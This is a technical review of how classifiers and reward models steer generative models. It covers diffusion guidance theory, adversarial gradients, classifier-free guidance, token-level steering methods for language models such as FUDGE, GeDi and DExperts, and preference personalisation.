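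Sahu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 50-dimensional Gaussian data and two labels, where the true probability of the wanted label ran from 0.2 to 0.8 along the first coordinate. As they raised the ripple's frequency from 10 to 1,000 and reduced its height to match, the conditional KL fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the classifier's gradient stayed at about 0.343. The mean square of the true gradient is only about 0.18, so the error was larger than the true gradient even when the classifier's probabilities were almost perfect. With the faster ripple, the error rose from about 4 to about 300.

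The counterexample concerns gradients, not finished samples. A sine wave pushes left as often as right, so most of its effect would probably cancel over many random sampling steps, unlike the effect of errors that keep pushing the same way.

### What smoothness guarantees

The second half of the paper shows that ruling out ripples is enough. Let u be the difference between the true and the predicted log-probability. Integration by parts gives, in one dimension,

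E[u′(x)²] = −E[u(x) · (u″(x) + u′(x) · v(x))]

where E is the average over noisy images of the wanted class and v is the slope of their log density. The left side is the guidance error. Everything on the right is multiplied by u, which is small when the classifier is accurate, so the guidance error is small too as long as the derivatives stay bounded. The ripple escapes because its second derivative is of size 1/δ, and multiplying that by an error of size δ gives something that doesn't shrink.

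In the general theorem, the classifier has a conditional KL of at most ε² at a noise level with noise variance σ², and the wanted label has overall probability P(y). If the classifier is smooth, then

mean squared guidance error ≤ C · ε · (d + logarithmic terms) / (σ² · P(y))

where d is the number of values in the image and C is a constant. The error is of order dε, so halving it requires cutting the KL to a quarter. Sahu and colleagues also prove that no better dependence on ε is possible. Their example has labels assigned by a fair coin, so the true gradient is zero everywhere, and a classifier whose log-odds carry a gentler ripple, with height proportional to ε and frequency 1/√ε. Its second derivative stays bounded, its KL is of order ε², and its squared slope error is of order ε.

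The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The data lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do.
- The classifier is twice continuously differentiable, and its gradient and the sum of its second derivatives obey limits that the true label probabilities also obey.
- With high probability over noisy images of the class, both quantities also stay within tighter limits that depend on d and the noise level.
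- The wanted label has positive probability, and ε is at most P(y)/√2.

Sahu and colleagues concede that the tighter limits may fail for typical deep networks. The last condition is also severe, requiring a conditional KL below 0.0000005 nats for one of 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes. Even then, the bound multiplies ε by 1,000 because the label is rare and by 49,152 because a 128×128 colour image has that many values. The guarantee also weakens as the noise disappears, because the bound includes a factor of 1/σ². The theorem is more useful for identifying which properties of a guide matter than for certifying a particular guide.

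A second theorem carries the guidance error through to the samples. It bounds the KL divergence between the output of an ideal guided process, which has exact gradients, and the output of the real sampler. At a guidance scale s of 1 or more, the bound has roughly the form

C · (score error + s² · guidance error + step-size error) / P(y)ˢ

plus a term for starting from pure noise, which shrinks as the noising process gets longer. At s = 1 the ideal process ends at p(x|y). Above 1, the comparison is still with the ideal process and not with the tilted distribution. The bound also loosens quickly, because for a label with probability 1/1,000 the denominator multiplies the errors by 1,000 at s = 1 and by a million at s = 2.

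Two further experiments support the positive result. In the first, Sahu and colleagues fitted a smooth classifier to data from two Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, using between 200 and 5,000 training samples. The KL divergence and the guidance error fell together as the training set grew.

The second used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two networks had the same layers but different activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. One used smooth functions and the other used functions with kinks. They classified noisy digits almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.861 and losses of 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth network had much smaller gradients and second derivatives, and a separate classifier recognised more of the digits generated under its guidance. This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one pair of networks on an easy dataset.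 The effective steering strength may also have differed, since the gradients differed in size.

### Adversarial gradients

Image classifiers have harmful gradient errors. A few small steps along the gradient can often change a network's prediction to a completely different class while the image looks the same to a person. Researchers call such a change to the image an adversarial attack, and they call a gradient that points toward one an adversarial gradient.

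These changes work because small effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a small colour image has 49,152 values, each between 0 and 1, and the log-probability of "goldfinch" has a slope of 0.02 in each value. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the log-probability is hardly visible, but if the slopes hold over that distance, the log-probability rises by 49,152 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 9.8. This multiplies the probability by about 18,600, enough to take it from 0.001% to 19%.

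A guided sampler, like an adversarial attacker, repeatedly moves an image along a classifier's gradient. But the diffusion model also pulls the image back toward realistic pictures at every step, which should remove some of the meaningless changes. How many remain depends on the classifier and the steering strength.

One remedy is to train the classifier against attacks. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, the researchers added noise to each training image, altered the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps meant to fool the classifier, and trained the classifier to label the result correctly. Each attack could move the image by a distance of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per value if spread evenly, and stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier. Without early stopping, attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the network at the start of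 training. Because each attack uses the classifier's gradient, the training loss depends on that gradient.

The paper also offers a proof that ordinary training leaves gradients free to vary. The proof adds the same arbitrary function to the network's raw score for every class, which changes the gradients of the raw scores but not the loss. However, guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which this addition leaves unchanged. The ripple construction is the better argument because it changes that gradient.

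The tests used 128×128 ImageNet images, a generator conditioned on the class label, and the same classifier architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol. The table compares Dhariwal and Nichol's ordinary noise-trained classifier with the robust one.

| Guidance scale | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
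| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The robust guide does at least as well as the ordinary one on both measures at every scale, so it didn't just trade variety for quality at a different rate. But the improvement is small. The best FID was 2.85 with the robust guide, 2.97 with the ordinary one, and 5.91 without guidance. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures, the best scores were 7.58 with the robust guide and 7.62 with the ordinary one.

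Human evaluators slightly preferred pictures guided by the robust classifier to those guided by the ordinary one. They compared 200 pairs, each generated from the same class and starting noise, and chose the picture that looked more realistic and better matched the class. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest indicated no preference. Where the ordinary classifier did better, its pictures mostly had better lighting, saturation and focus.

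### Classifiers trained on clean pictures

Adversarial gradients are a greater problem for off-the-shelf classifiers, which were trained only on clean pictures. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain why noise helps in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. If a loss never exceeds C, then its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a slope of at most about 0.8 · C/σ, however jagged the original loss is. For example, averaging the ripple δ · sin(x/δ) over such noise multiplies it by exp(−σ²/(2δ²)), which is about four millionths when δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05.

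This result describes an exact average. A network trained on noisy images only approximates that average and may have ripples of its own, and the smoothing fades as σ goes to zero. Still, noise-trained and standard classifiers behave differently in practice. Shen and colleagues started from a random background and took 1,000 steps along a classifier's gradient, without any diffusion model. The result looked recognisably like the target, a cock or a goldfinch, when they used a noise-trained classifier, but not when they used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean pictures.

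The same researchers used ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet generator toward "indigo bird", giving the classifier the predicted clean image at each step. In one run, the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the generator failed to produce the bird. As with Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model at a scale of 1, a good score from the guiding classifier did not mean that guidance had worked.

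Shen and colleagues suggest averaging the gradient over several altered copies of the predicted clean image, such as shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered ones. An adversarial pattern that works on one copy may fail on another, but a bird's shape survives the changes. With ten alterations, the target's colours and shape began to appear in ResNet-50's gradients. Combined with an adaptive step size, the method also improved ImageNet pictures generated from text with CLIP as the guide. A larger version of CLIP scored the results at 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM and 25.7 for universal guidance. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the step size, and the two versions of CLIP may share weaknesses. Shen and colleagues also say that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

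A year earlier, in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) had viewed off-the-shelf classifiers more favourably. Because the true gradient is hard to measure, they assessed calibration instead. If a classifier is calibrated, then about 70% of the pictures it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a class, for example, do belong to it. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence, averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, and then averaged the results over the sampling steps.

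The measurements used 128-pixel ImageNet images and a generator conditioned on the class label. The FID values below come from 10,000 images each, so they are higher than values computed from the usual 50,000.

| Guide | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet on the noisy image | 0.36 | 8.61 |
| ResNet on the predicted clean image | 0.28 to 0.35 | 7.17 |
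| The same, with the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |
| ResNet on the predicted clean image, smoothed | 0.07 | 6.61 |

The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated only during the last 50 of the 250 steps, when little noise remained. Oddly, training on noisy pictures helped least when noise was heavy. This may be partly because the generator used the label when it predicted the clean image, so the picture ResNet received already contained some information about the label.

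Ma and colleagues conclude that better calibration is associated with better images. The overall trend supports this, but ResNet on noisy images was better calibrated than the noise-trained classifier and still produced a worse FID. The third row gives a range because the paper reports different calibration errors for the same FID of 7.17, so small differences in calibration probably mean little.

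The smoothed version in the last row required no retraining. ResNet's activation function, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, which leaves a kink at zero. Softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx)), rounds off the kink, and a smaller β rounds it more. Replacing ReLU with Softplus at β = 3 improved both calibration and FID, in line with the later theorem on smoothness.

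They also kept the guidance from fading in the last 50 steps. A classifier's log-probability is the raw score of the wanted class minus a term that sums over all classes. As the classifier becomes confident, the gradients of the two parts cancel and the guidance fades. Halving the raw scores inside the second term kept the guidance going and lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27. The resulting direction is no longer the gradient of log p(y|x), so the gain can't have come from estimating that gradient more accurately.

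With all the changes and 50,000 pictures, an off-the-shelf ResNet-101 reached an FID of 2.19, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier. It also avoided the more than 200 GPU-hours needed to train that classifier. On DiT, a stronger generator that made 256-pixel pictures, the same approach lowered FID only from 2.27 to 2.12. FID is computed with a network that, like the ResNet, was trained to classify ImageNet, so some of these gains may come from features the two networks share.

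The favourable and unfavourable findings about off-the-shelf classifiers are compatible because the tests used the guides differently. In the 2023 tests, the generator was already conditioned on the class, and the guide only sharpened the result. In the "indigo bird" and text-guided tests, the guide alone had to steer the generator towards the requested content, so a bad gradient can do more harm.

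*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) shows how much the samples can depend on the classifier. Its simplest experiment used one-dimensional data in two clusters, at −1 and 1, and changed only the classifier, keeping the generator and starting noise fixed. With a linear classifier at a scale of 1, a considerable share of the samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. A nonlinear classifier produced entirely different paths. Imperfect networks and a finite number of steps are more likely causes of the problem than the derivation's assumption that noise is added without regard to the label, which the paper partly blames. The standard noising process satisfies that assumption by design.

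Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet generators that newer models have replaced. The problem may well remain, since guiding FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2 improved only the HPS v2 score in Kim's 2026 tests. Adversarial gradients are one possible cause, but the same pattern would appear if HPS v2 scored images by unusual criteria.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans raised the concern that guided images might score well on FID and the Inception Score partly because adversarial gradients fool the image classifier on which both metrics rely. They removed the guidance classifier to find out whether guidance could work without this risk.

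Their method, classifier-free guidance, trains one diffusion network to predict noise both with and without a label. During training, the label is replaced at random by an empty one. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(xₙ, y) − w · ε(xₙ)

With w = 0 this is ordinary sampling with a label. A larger w exaggerates whatever the label changes in the prediction.

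The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Since p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)/p(x), the gradient of its logarithm is the score function with the label minus the score function without it. A generator that can compute both score functions therefore contains an implicit classifier. In the one-dimensional example, the base distribution has the score function −x, and the conditional distribution, with mean 1 and variance 0.5, has the score function 2 − 2x. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2 − x, which is the gradient of the classifier in that example.

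Ho and Salimans argue that a step in this direction can't be a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, because the formula contains no classifier gradient. They add that the two predictions come from unconstrained networks, so their difference is in general not the gradient of any function, including any classifier's log-probability. The method still achieved a similar trade-off between FID and the Inception Score, which is good evidence that guidance can improve these metrics without following a classifier's gradient.

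The earlier gains from classifier guidance may not have been genuine, since the same improvement in a metric can have two different causes. The classifier-free direction may also be inaccurate, because it is a difference between two estimates and w multiplies the errors in that difference. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that a classifier obtained by applying Bayes' rule to an imperfect generative model is not guaranteed to be good.

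Pictures can also get inflated scores without being guided by the scorer's gradient, as the oversaturated ones in *Guidance Matters* did. The argument therefore rules out only one cause of inflated scores.

Classifier-free guidance can steer a frozen generator only with labels or prompts that the generator learned in training. Steering toward a new class or one user's taste still requires an external guide or further training of the generator.

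### A checklist for choosing a guide

1. Check every noise level the guide will face. Measure its loss and accuracy separately at, say, ten levels, because a good average can hide a range in which the guide is useless. If it has seen only clean pictures, give it the predicted clean image, and consider a noise-trained guide for the steps where it does better.

2. Test smoothness directly. Move an input a small distance, and compare the actual change in log-probability with the change that the gradient predicts. Repeat this in several directions and at several distances. In the ripple example with δ = 0.001, the two would disagree badly at a distance of 0.01, where a smooth classifier would show almost no discrepancy. If the guide fails, smoother activation functions and averaging over altered copies are the cheapest remedies, and adversarial training is a more expensive one.

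3. Measure calibration, but never alone. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% for every picture is perfectly calibrated, and its gradient is zero. A useful guide needs a low loss as well, preferably on pictures from the generator it will steer.

4. Look at the gradients. Start from noise or a plain background, follow the guide's gradient for about 1,000 steps without the generator, and see whether anything like the request appears. For a guide that takes noisy images, lower the noise level it receives along the way. If the guide's score climbs while the picture remains meaningless texture, the generator would have to supply all the realism, and stronger steering would make that harder.

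## Reweighting a language model's next words with a classifier

A guided image sampler needs a gradient because it can't score every possible next image. A language model picks each token from a finite vocabulary, so a classifier can score each candidate, and the sampler can multiply the model's probabilities by these scores. Most steering methods for text work this way. They avoid the gradient errors of image classifiers, but they have to score a text from only its opening words.

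### From Bayes' rule to the next token

Let x₁:ᵢ₋₁ be the prefix, meaning the text so far, and let a be an attribute that the finished text should have, such as politeness. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply Bayes' rule to the next token xᵢ:

p(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁:ᵢ)

The first factor on the right is the base model's probability for the token. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if the base model continues from the prefix with that token added.

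Suppose a user wants a positive restaurant review, the model has written "The soup was", and there are only three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Base | Chance of a positive review | Product | Steered | Steered, chance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

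The products sum to 0.30, which is the chance of a positive review before the word is chosen. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the steered probabilities. "Cold" still has a probability of 0.20 because one in ten reviews that start this way is positive. The soup may be gazpacho, for example, which is meant to be served cold.

Each step therefore multiplies the base probability by p(a | x₁:ᵢ) / p(a | x₁:ᵢ₋₁). Over a whole text, the numerator of one step cancels the denominator of the next, leaving p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a), which is exactly the target distribution p(x|a). Unlike the image version, which needed a Taylor expansion, the text version needs no approximation if the prefix probabilities are correct.

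### Scoring a text before it is finished

A classifier trained on finished reviews has not been trained to score "The soup was cold" as an opening. It may score the phrase as a complete, negative review, when the sampler needs a prediction of how reviews with this opening usually end. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for reward models, that Bradley-Terry training on finished texts does not constrain the scores of prefixes. In the extreme case, a reward model could score every finished text correctly but give every prefix a score of zero, so it would have no effect on generation until the last token.

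Yang and Klein address this by training the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the full text. The classifier learns how often a given prefix leads to a text with the attribute, so it can steer the model towards words that make the attribute more likely later. In one of their examples, the model had to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left the tenth syllable for "clear".

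The classifier's training texts should ideally come from the base model, because the formula concerns how that model would continue a text. For their poetry and topic experiments, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, the model they were steering. A classifier trained on human writing would learn how people continue a text, which may differ from how the model does.

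With a reward model as guide, the exact next-token rule comes from summing the tilted distribution over all possible endings:

p_λ(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) · V(x₁:ᵢ), where V(x₁:ᵢ) = E[exp(λ · r(x)) | x₁:ᵢ]

V is the value function, the average exponentiated score of the texts the base model would produce from this prefix. When r(x) = log p(a|x) and λ = 1, V reduces to Yang and Klein's probability.

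In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead learn the average score itself and exponentiate it afterwards. They prove that this is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence one token at a time, assuming the unsteered model writes the rest of the text.

The order of averaging and exponentiating matters when a prefix can lead to very different rewards. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so a guide based on averages ranks the second prefix higher, even though the text with the highest reward starts with the first. They conclude that a prefix should get the score of its best possible ending, regardless of what the base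 model would probably write.

That conclusion is too strong if the target is the tilted distribution, which includes the base model by design. The exact value function is higher for the first opening at λ = 1 (202 versus 55) and for the second at λ = 0.1 (1.49 versus 1.19). The order switches at about λ = 0.34. Scoring by the best ending is correct only in the limit of very strong steering.

Training a scorer on preferences between prefixes can also lead it to rank the opening of the best response too low. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on prefixes, assuming that the opening of a preferred text is also preferable. The 2025 paper shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the best response beats a rival, and the rival beats two poor responses that begin like the best one. The shared opening then wins only one of its three comparisons, so the scorer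 ranks it below the rival's opening.

### The early designs

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) is the closest text equivalent of classifier guidance for images. Tokens are discrete and have no gradient to follow, so PPLM changes the hidden states that the network has stored for the earlier words. Before each new token, it takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on these states to raise a small classifier's log-probability for the desired attribute. Without safeguards, this soon produced adversarial text, which scored well with the classifier but wasn't fluent. To keep the text fluent, Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty and mixed the steered probabilities with the original ones.

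In tests on GPT-2 with one sample per prompt, steering toward a topic raised the share of texts that human raters found on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Steering sentiment raised the share of texts with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell more, from 3.54 to 2.79.

*Classifiers of the future text.* FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, uses only the base model's output probabilities. It completed Shakespearean couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM and unsteered GPT-2. In a comparison of topic control, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE generated the 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Glandorf and colleagues have since used FUDGE to steer a Llama model toward particular grammatical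 constructions in dialogue, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes.

*Language models as guides.* An ordinary classifier has to be run on each candidate token separately, which takes a lot of computation for a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens or more. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a language model that can generate text in either of two classes, such as positive and negative. One pass with each label gives the probability of every next token under both classes, and Bayes' rule converts these into class probabilities. If the text so far is equally likely to be positive or negative, and "wonderful" has probability 0.04 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, then adding it makes the text 80% likely to be positive. Comparing the classes also cancels out much of what they share. Without the comparison,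 a guide trained on film reviews would push every text toward films.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an "expert" p₊ trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" p₋ trained on unwanted text:

p_steered(xᵢ) ∝ p(xᵢ) · (p₊(xᵢ) / p₋(xᵢ))^α

where all three probabilities depend on the prefix. In the example above, "wonderful" would gain a factor of 4 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. Without steering, 52% of prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. With DExperts it was 12.8%, and with GeDi 21.7%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with DExperts and to 60.0 with GeDi. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, judged the toxicity, but human raters also found the DExperts texts less toxic than those of every rival method. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi's toxicity score.

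*Learned value functions.* Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a network, called a prefix scorer, to predict the final reward from a prefix, using either the rewards of finished texts or the network's own predictions one token later. When the reward was response length, reweighting tokens gave more reward for a given KL divergence than two standard fine-tuning methods. It gave little improvement for helpfulness and harmlessness, possibly because the prefix scorers were too inaccurate. On finished responses, they gave the higher score to the response people preferred in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Using the same scorers to choose between longer stretches of text worked much better.

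The extra work per token differs greatly between these designs.

| Method | Guide | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Small classifier on hidden states | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes through the generator |
| FUDGE | Small prefix classifier | One rating for each of 200 candidates |
| GeDi | Language model with two labels | Two forward passes through the guide |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | One forward pass through each |
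| Controlled decoding | Value network | One pass if it rates all tokens together, otherwise one per candidate |

Krause and colleagues timed two of these methods on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Unsteered generation took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and PPLM 3.116. In the 2025 tests by Rashid and colleagues, generating a summary took 19.4 seconds with a reward model that scored each candidate separately and 2.99 seconds with one that scored the whole vocabulary in a single call.

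### Guidance as policy improvement

All of these guides need new training, or at least a new classifier, when the user's wishes change. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, train one generator that can adapt to many reward formulas afterwards. The method suits cases where software can measure the properties y of a finished output and the reward r(y) is a formula that trades them off. Their test case is drug design, where y might include a molecule's weight and solubility.

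The argument comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a model by rewarding its outputs. A policy is a rule for choosing the next token, and the Q-function gives the expected final reward if the model picks a given token and then follows its usual policy. Shifting probability toward tokens with a higher Q raises the expected reward, which is called policy improvement. This is only one step of improvement, because Q is calculated as if the old policy chose all the later tokens.

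If the generator can also write to a given list of properties, Bayes' rule supplies Q without a value network:

Q(xᵢ) = Σ_y r(y) · p(y | x₁:ᵢ₋₁) · p(xᵢ | y, x₁:ᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁)

A token that becomes more probable when the model aims for high-reward properties gets a high Q. The sum covers too many property lists to compute, so Peysakhovich and Berman sample m of them from real molecules. They standardise the rewards of these lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives weights Aⱼ, and add this correction to each token's log-probability:

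γ · (1/m) · Σⱼ Aⱼ · [log p(xᵢ | yⱼ, x₁:ᵢ₋₁) − log p(xᵢ | x₁:ᵢ₋₁)]

With two lists, one good and one bad, the weights are 1 and −1, and the correction becomes (γ/2) · log(p₊/p₋). This is the DExperts formula with α = γ/2, so the new method can be seen as DExperts with many graded experts inside one network.

The correction only approximates Q because it uses log-ratios instead of ratios and samples properties from the whole dataset instead of from those the current prefix can still lead to. The paper justifies the logarithm with an inequality that requires positive weights, but some standardised rewards are negative. A simpler justification is that log z is close to z − 1 when z is near 1. If the sampled properties also matched the prefix, the correction would be roughly proportional to how much a token's Q exceeds the average.

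Peysakhovich and Berman trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to take a list of up to 25 properties and write a molecule as a string of characters. They then tried 24 reward formulas, each involving one to four properties. In the table, 0 is the average reward of the unsteered model and 1 is the reward of the ideal property list for that formula.

| Method | Mean reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
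| Guidance, 2 property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Guidance, 8 lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ideal property list in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 lists did about as well as 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and its molecules stayed diverse. Reinforcement learning also has to start again for every formula. The longest training runs had a high mean partly because a few formulas have no upper limit, and for these the runs produced molecules unlike any in the training data, including one that scored 2.84.

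Asking for the ideal properties gave the highest median reward, but the user has to know what they are, and molecules that combine them may be very rare. For a reward formula that favours drug-likeness but penalises solubility in fat, asking for the ideal properties scored −0.14, while guidance with 64 property lists scored 0.59.

For every token, the method needs one forward pass per list plus one without a list, so 64 lists require 65 passes. The results come from an unusually favourable setting, because software computes the reward exactly from the finished molecule and sampling is not exposed to the errors of a learned reward model. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules partly because standard preference datasets for language models contain few real trade-offs, and it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

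### Words outside the shortlist

To save computation, most of these methods rate only the base model's most probable tokens. FUDGE rates the top 200. If "exquisite" ranked 201st in the soup example, it could not appear at any steering strength, even if the classifier gave it a 99% chance of leading to a positive review. The first section described the same limit for pictures with a base probability of zero, but here the sampler sets the probability to zero.

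A longer shortlist helps, but the gains shrink. In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, texts contained an average of 0.54 related topic words when the classifier rated 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. A short list is probably less of a problem for avoiding something than for producing it, because avoiding an insult takes only one harmless alternative on the list, while using a rare technical term requires that term to be there. Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 most likely tokens from GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model, but still cut the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%.

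Shortlists also protect fluency, because a guide may rate a word highly even when it makes no sense in context. Peysakhovich and Berman sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the base probability. This may be why raising γ from 2 to 8 barely changed their results.

### Token by token or whole texts

Reweighting each token and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one differs from reweighting whole texts. Suppose a model writes two-word notices about a shop, starting with "Sadly" or "Luckily" with equal probability. After "Sadly" it writes "open" 10% of the time and "closed" 90% of the time, and after "Luckily" these percentages are reversed. The guide multiplies the weight of any notice that ends in "open" by ten.

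| Notice | Base | Whole texts tilted | Second word only | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadly open | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.263 | 0.072 |
| Sadly closed | 0.45 | 0.082 | 0.237 | 0.065 |
| Luckily open | 0.45 | 0.818 | 0.495 | 0.854 |
| Luckily closed | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Total "open" | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.758 | 0.926 |

In the "second word only" column, the guide gives both first words the same score, as a reward model trained on finished texts might. Half the notices then begin with "Sadly", and reweighting the second word can't change the first. The exact value function would give "Sadly" a weight of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9 and "Luckily" a weight of 9.1. Sampling with these weights reproduces the "whole texts tilted" column exactly. The last column uses the average score, as controlled decoding does, and overshoots slightly.

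The discrepancy arises because the number that rescales the probabilities depends on the prefix. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a related case, in which the sampler sharpens the model's own probabilities by raising them to a power. Sharpening token by token gives the same distribution as sharpening over whole texts only if the product of the rescaling numbers is the same for every text. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), sharpening over whole texts favours tokens with a few very probable continuations, while sharpening token by token favours tokens with many improbable ones.

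Sampling from the exact whole-text distribution does not always give better text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compared rescaling at each word with rescaling over whole texts, for samplers that restrict each next word to a shortlist. The whole-text version produced more repetition, and the paper suggests that moderate distortion of the distribution may help.

Raising a prefix classifier's probabilities to a power makes the method inexact, even if the classifier is perfect. If every finished review is clearly positive or clearly not, p(a|x) is always 1 or 0, so squaring it leaves the whole-text target unchanged. But squaring the prefix probabilities in the soup example cuts "cold" from 0.20 to 0.04. Since every sampled review was already positive, this only makes positive reviews with unpromising openings rarer. With an imperfect classifier, the extra strength may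 still be worth the loss of variety.

### Strong weights and fluency

In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, the strength setting is roughly the number of topic words the guide is meant to add to the text. As the setting rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the average number of related topic words rose from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76. Most of the loss in fluency came with the increase from 4 to 8. Perplexity rose from 38.6 to 40.7 and then to 56.5, while the grammar score was 0.79 at the first two settings and 0.74 at the last.

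How well steering works also depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer GPT-2 toward positive text on prompts that it had always continued negatively, and 36% of the new continuations were positive. On neutral prompts, with the same steering strength, 94% were positive.

A guide that doesn't account for future words can fail much more abruptly. Yang and Klein also tested a simple method that adds a fixed bonus to the log-probability of every word on a topic list. Raising the bonus from 4 to 8 increased the number of listed words per text from 0.57 to 1.90, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.74 to 0.09 because the model kept repeating the listed words. Perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5 because repetitive text is easy to predict, so checking only topic words and perplexity would have favored the worse setting.

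## Fitting the score to one user's preferences

A reward model usually learns from many people's choices, so steering with it moves outputs toward what people like on average. To fit the score to one person, a system has to learn that person's preferences from a small amount of data and turn them into weights on several scorers.

### What an average preference leaves out

Suppose one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones. A reward model trained on both users' preferences will give the two styles about the same score and satisfy neither user, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

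The answer most users prefer doesn't always get the highest reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. Suppose three of five users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though most users rank A first.

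Choices record which answer a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of low-income students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Because they are a minority, training on everyone's pooled choices gives their preference too little weight. The paper also warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who understand the aggregation rule can also use their labels to influence the result, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

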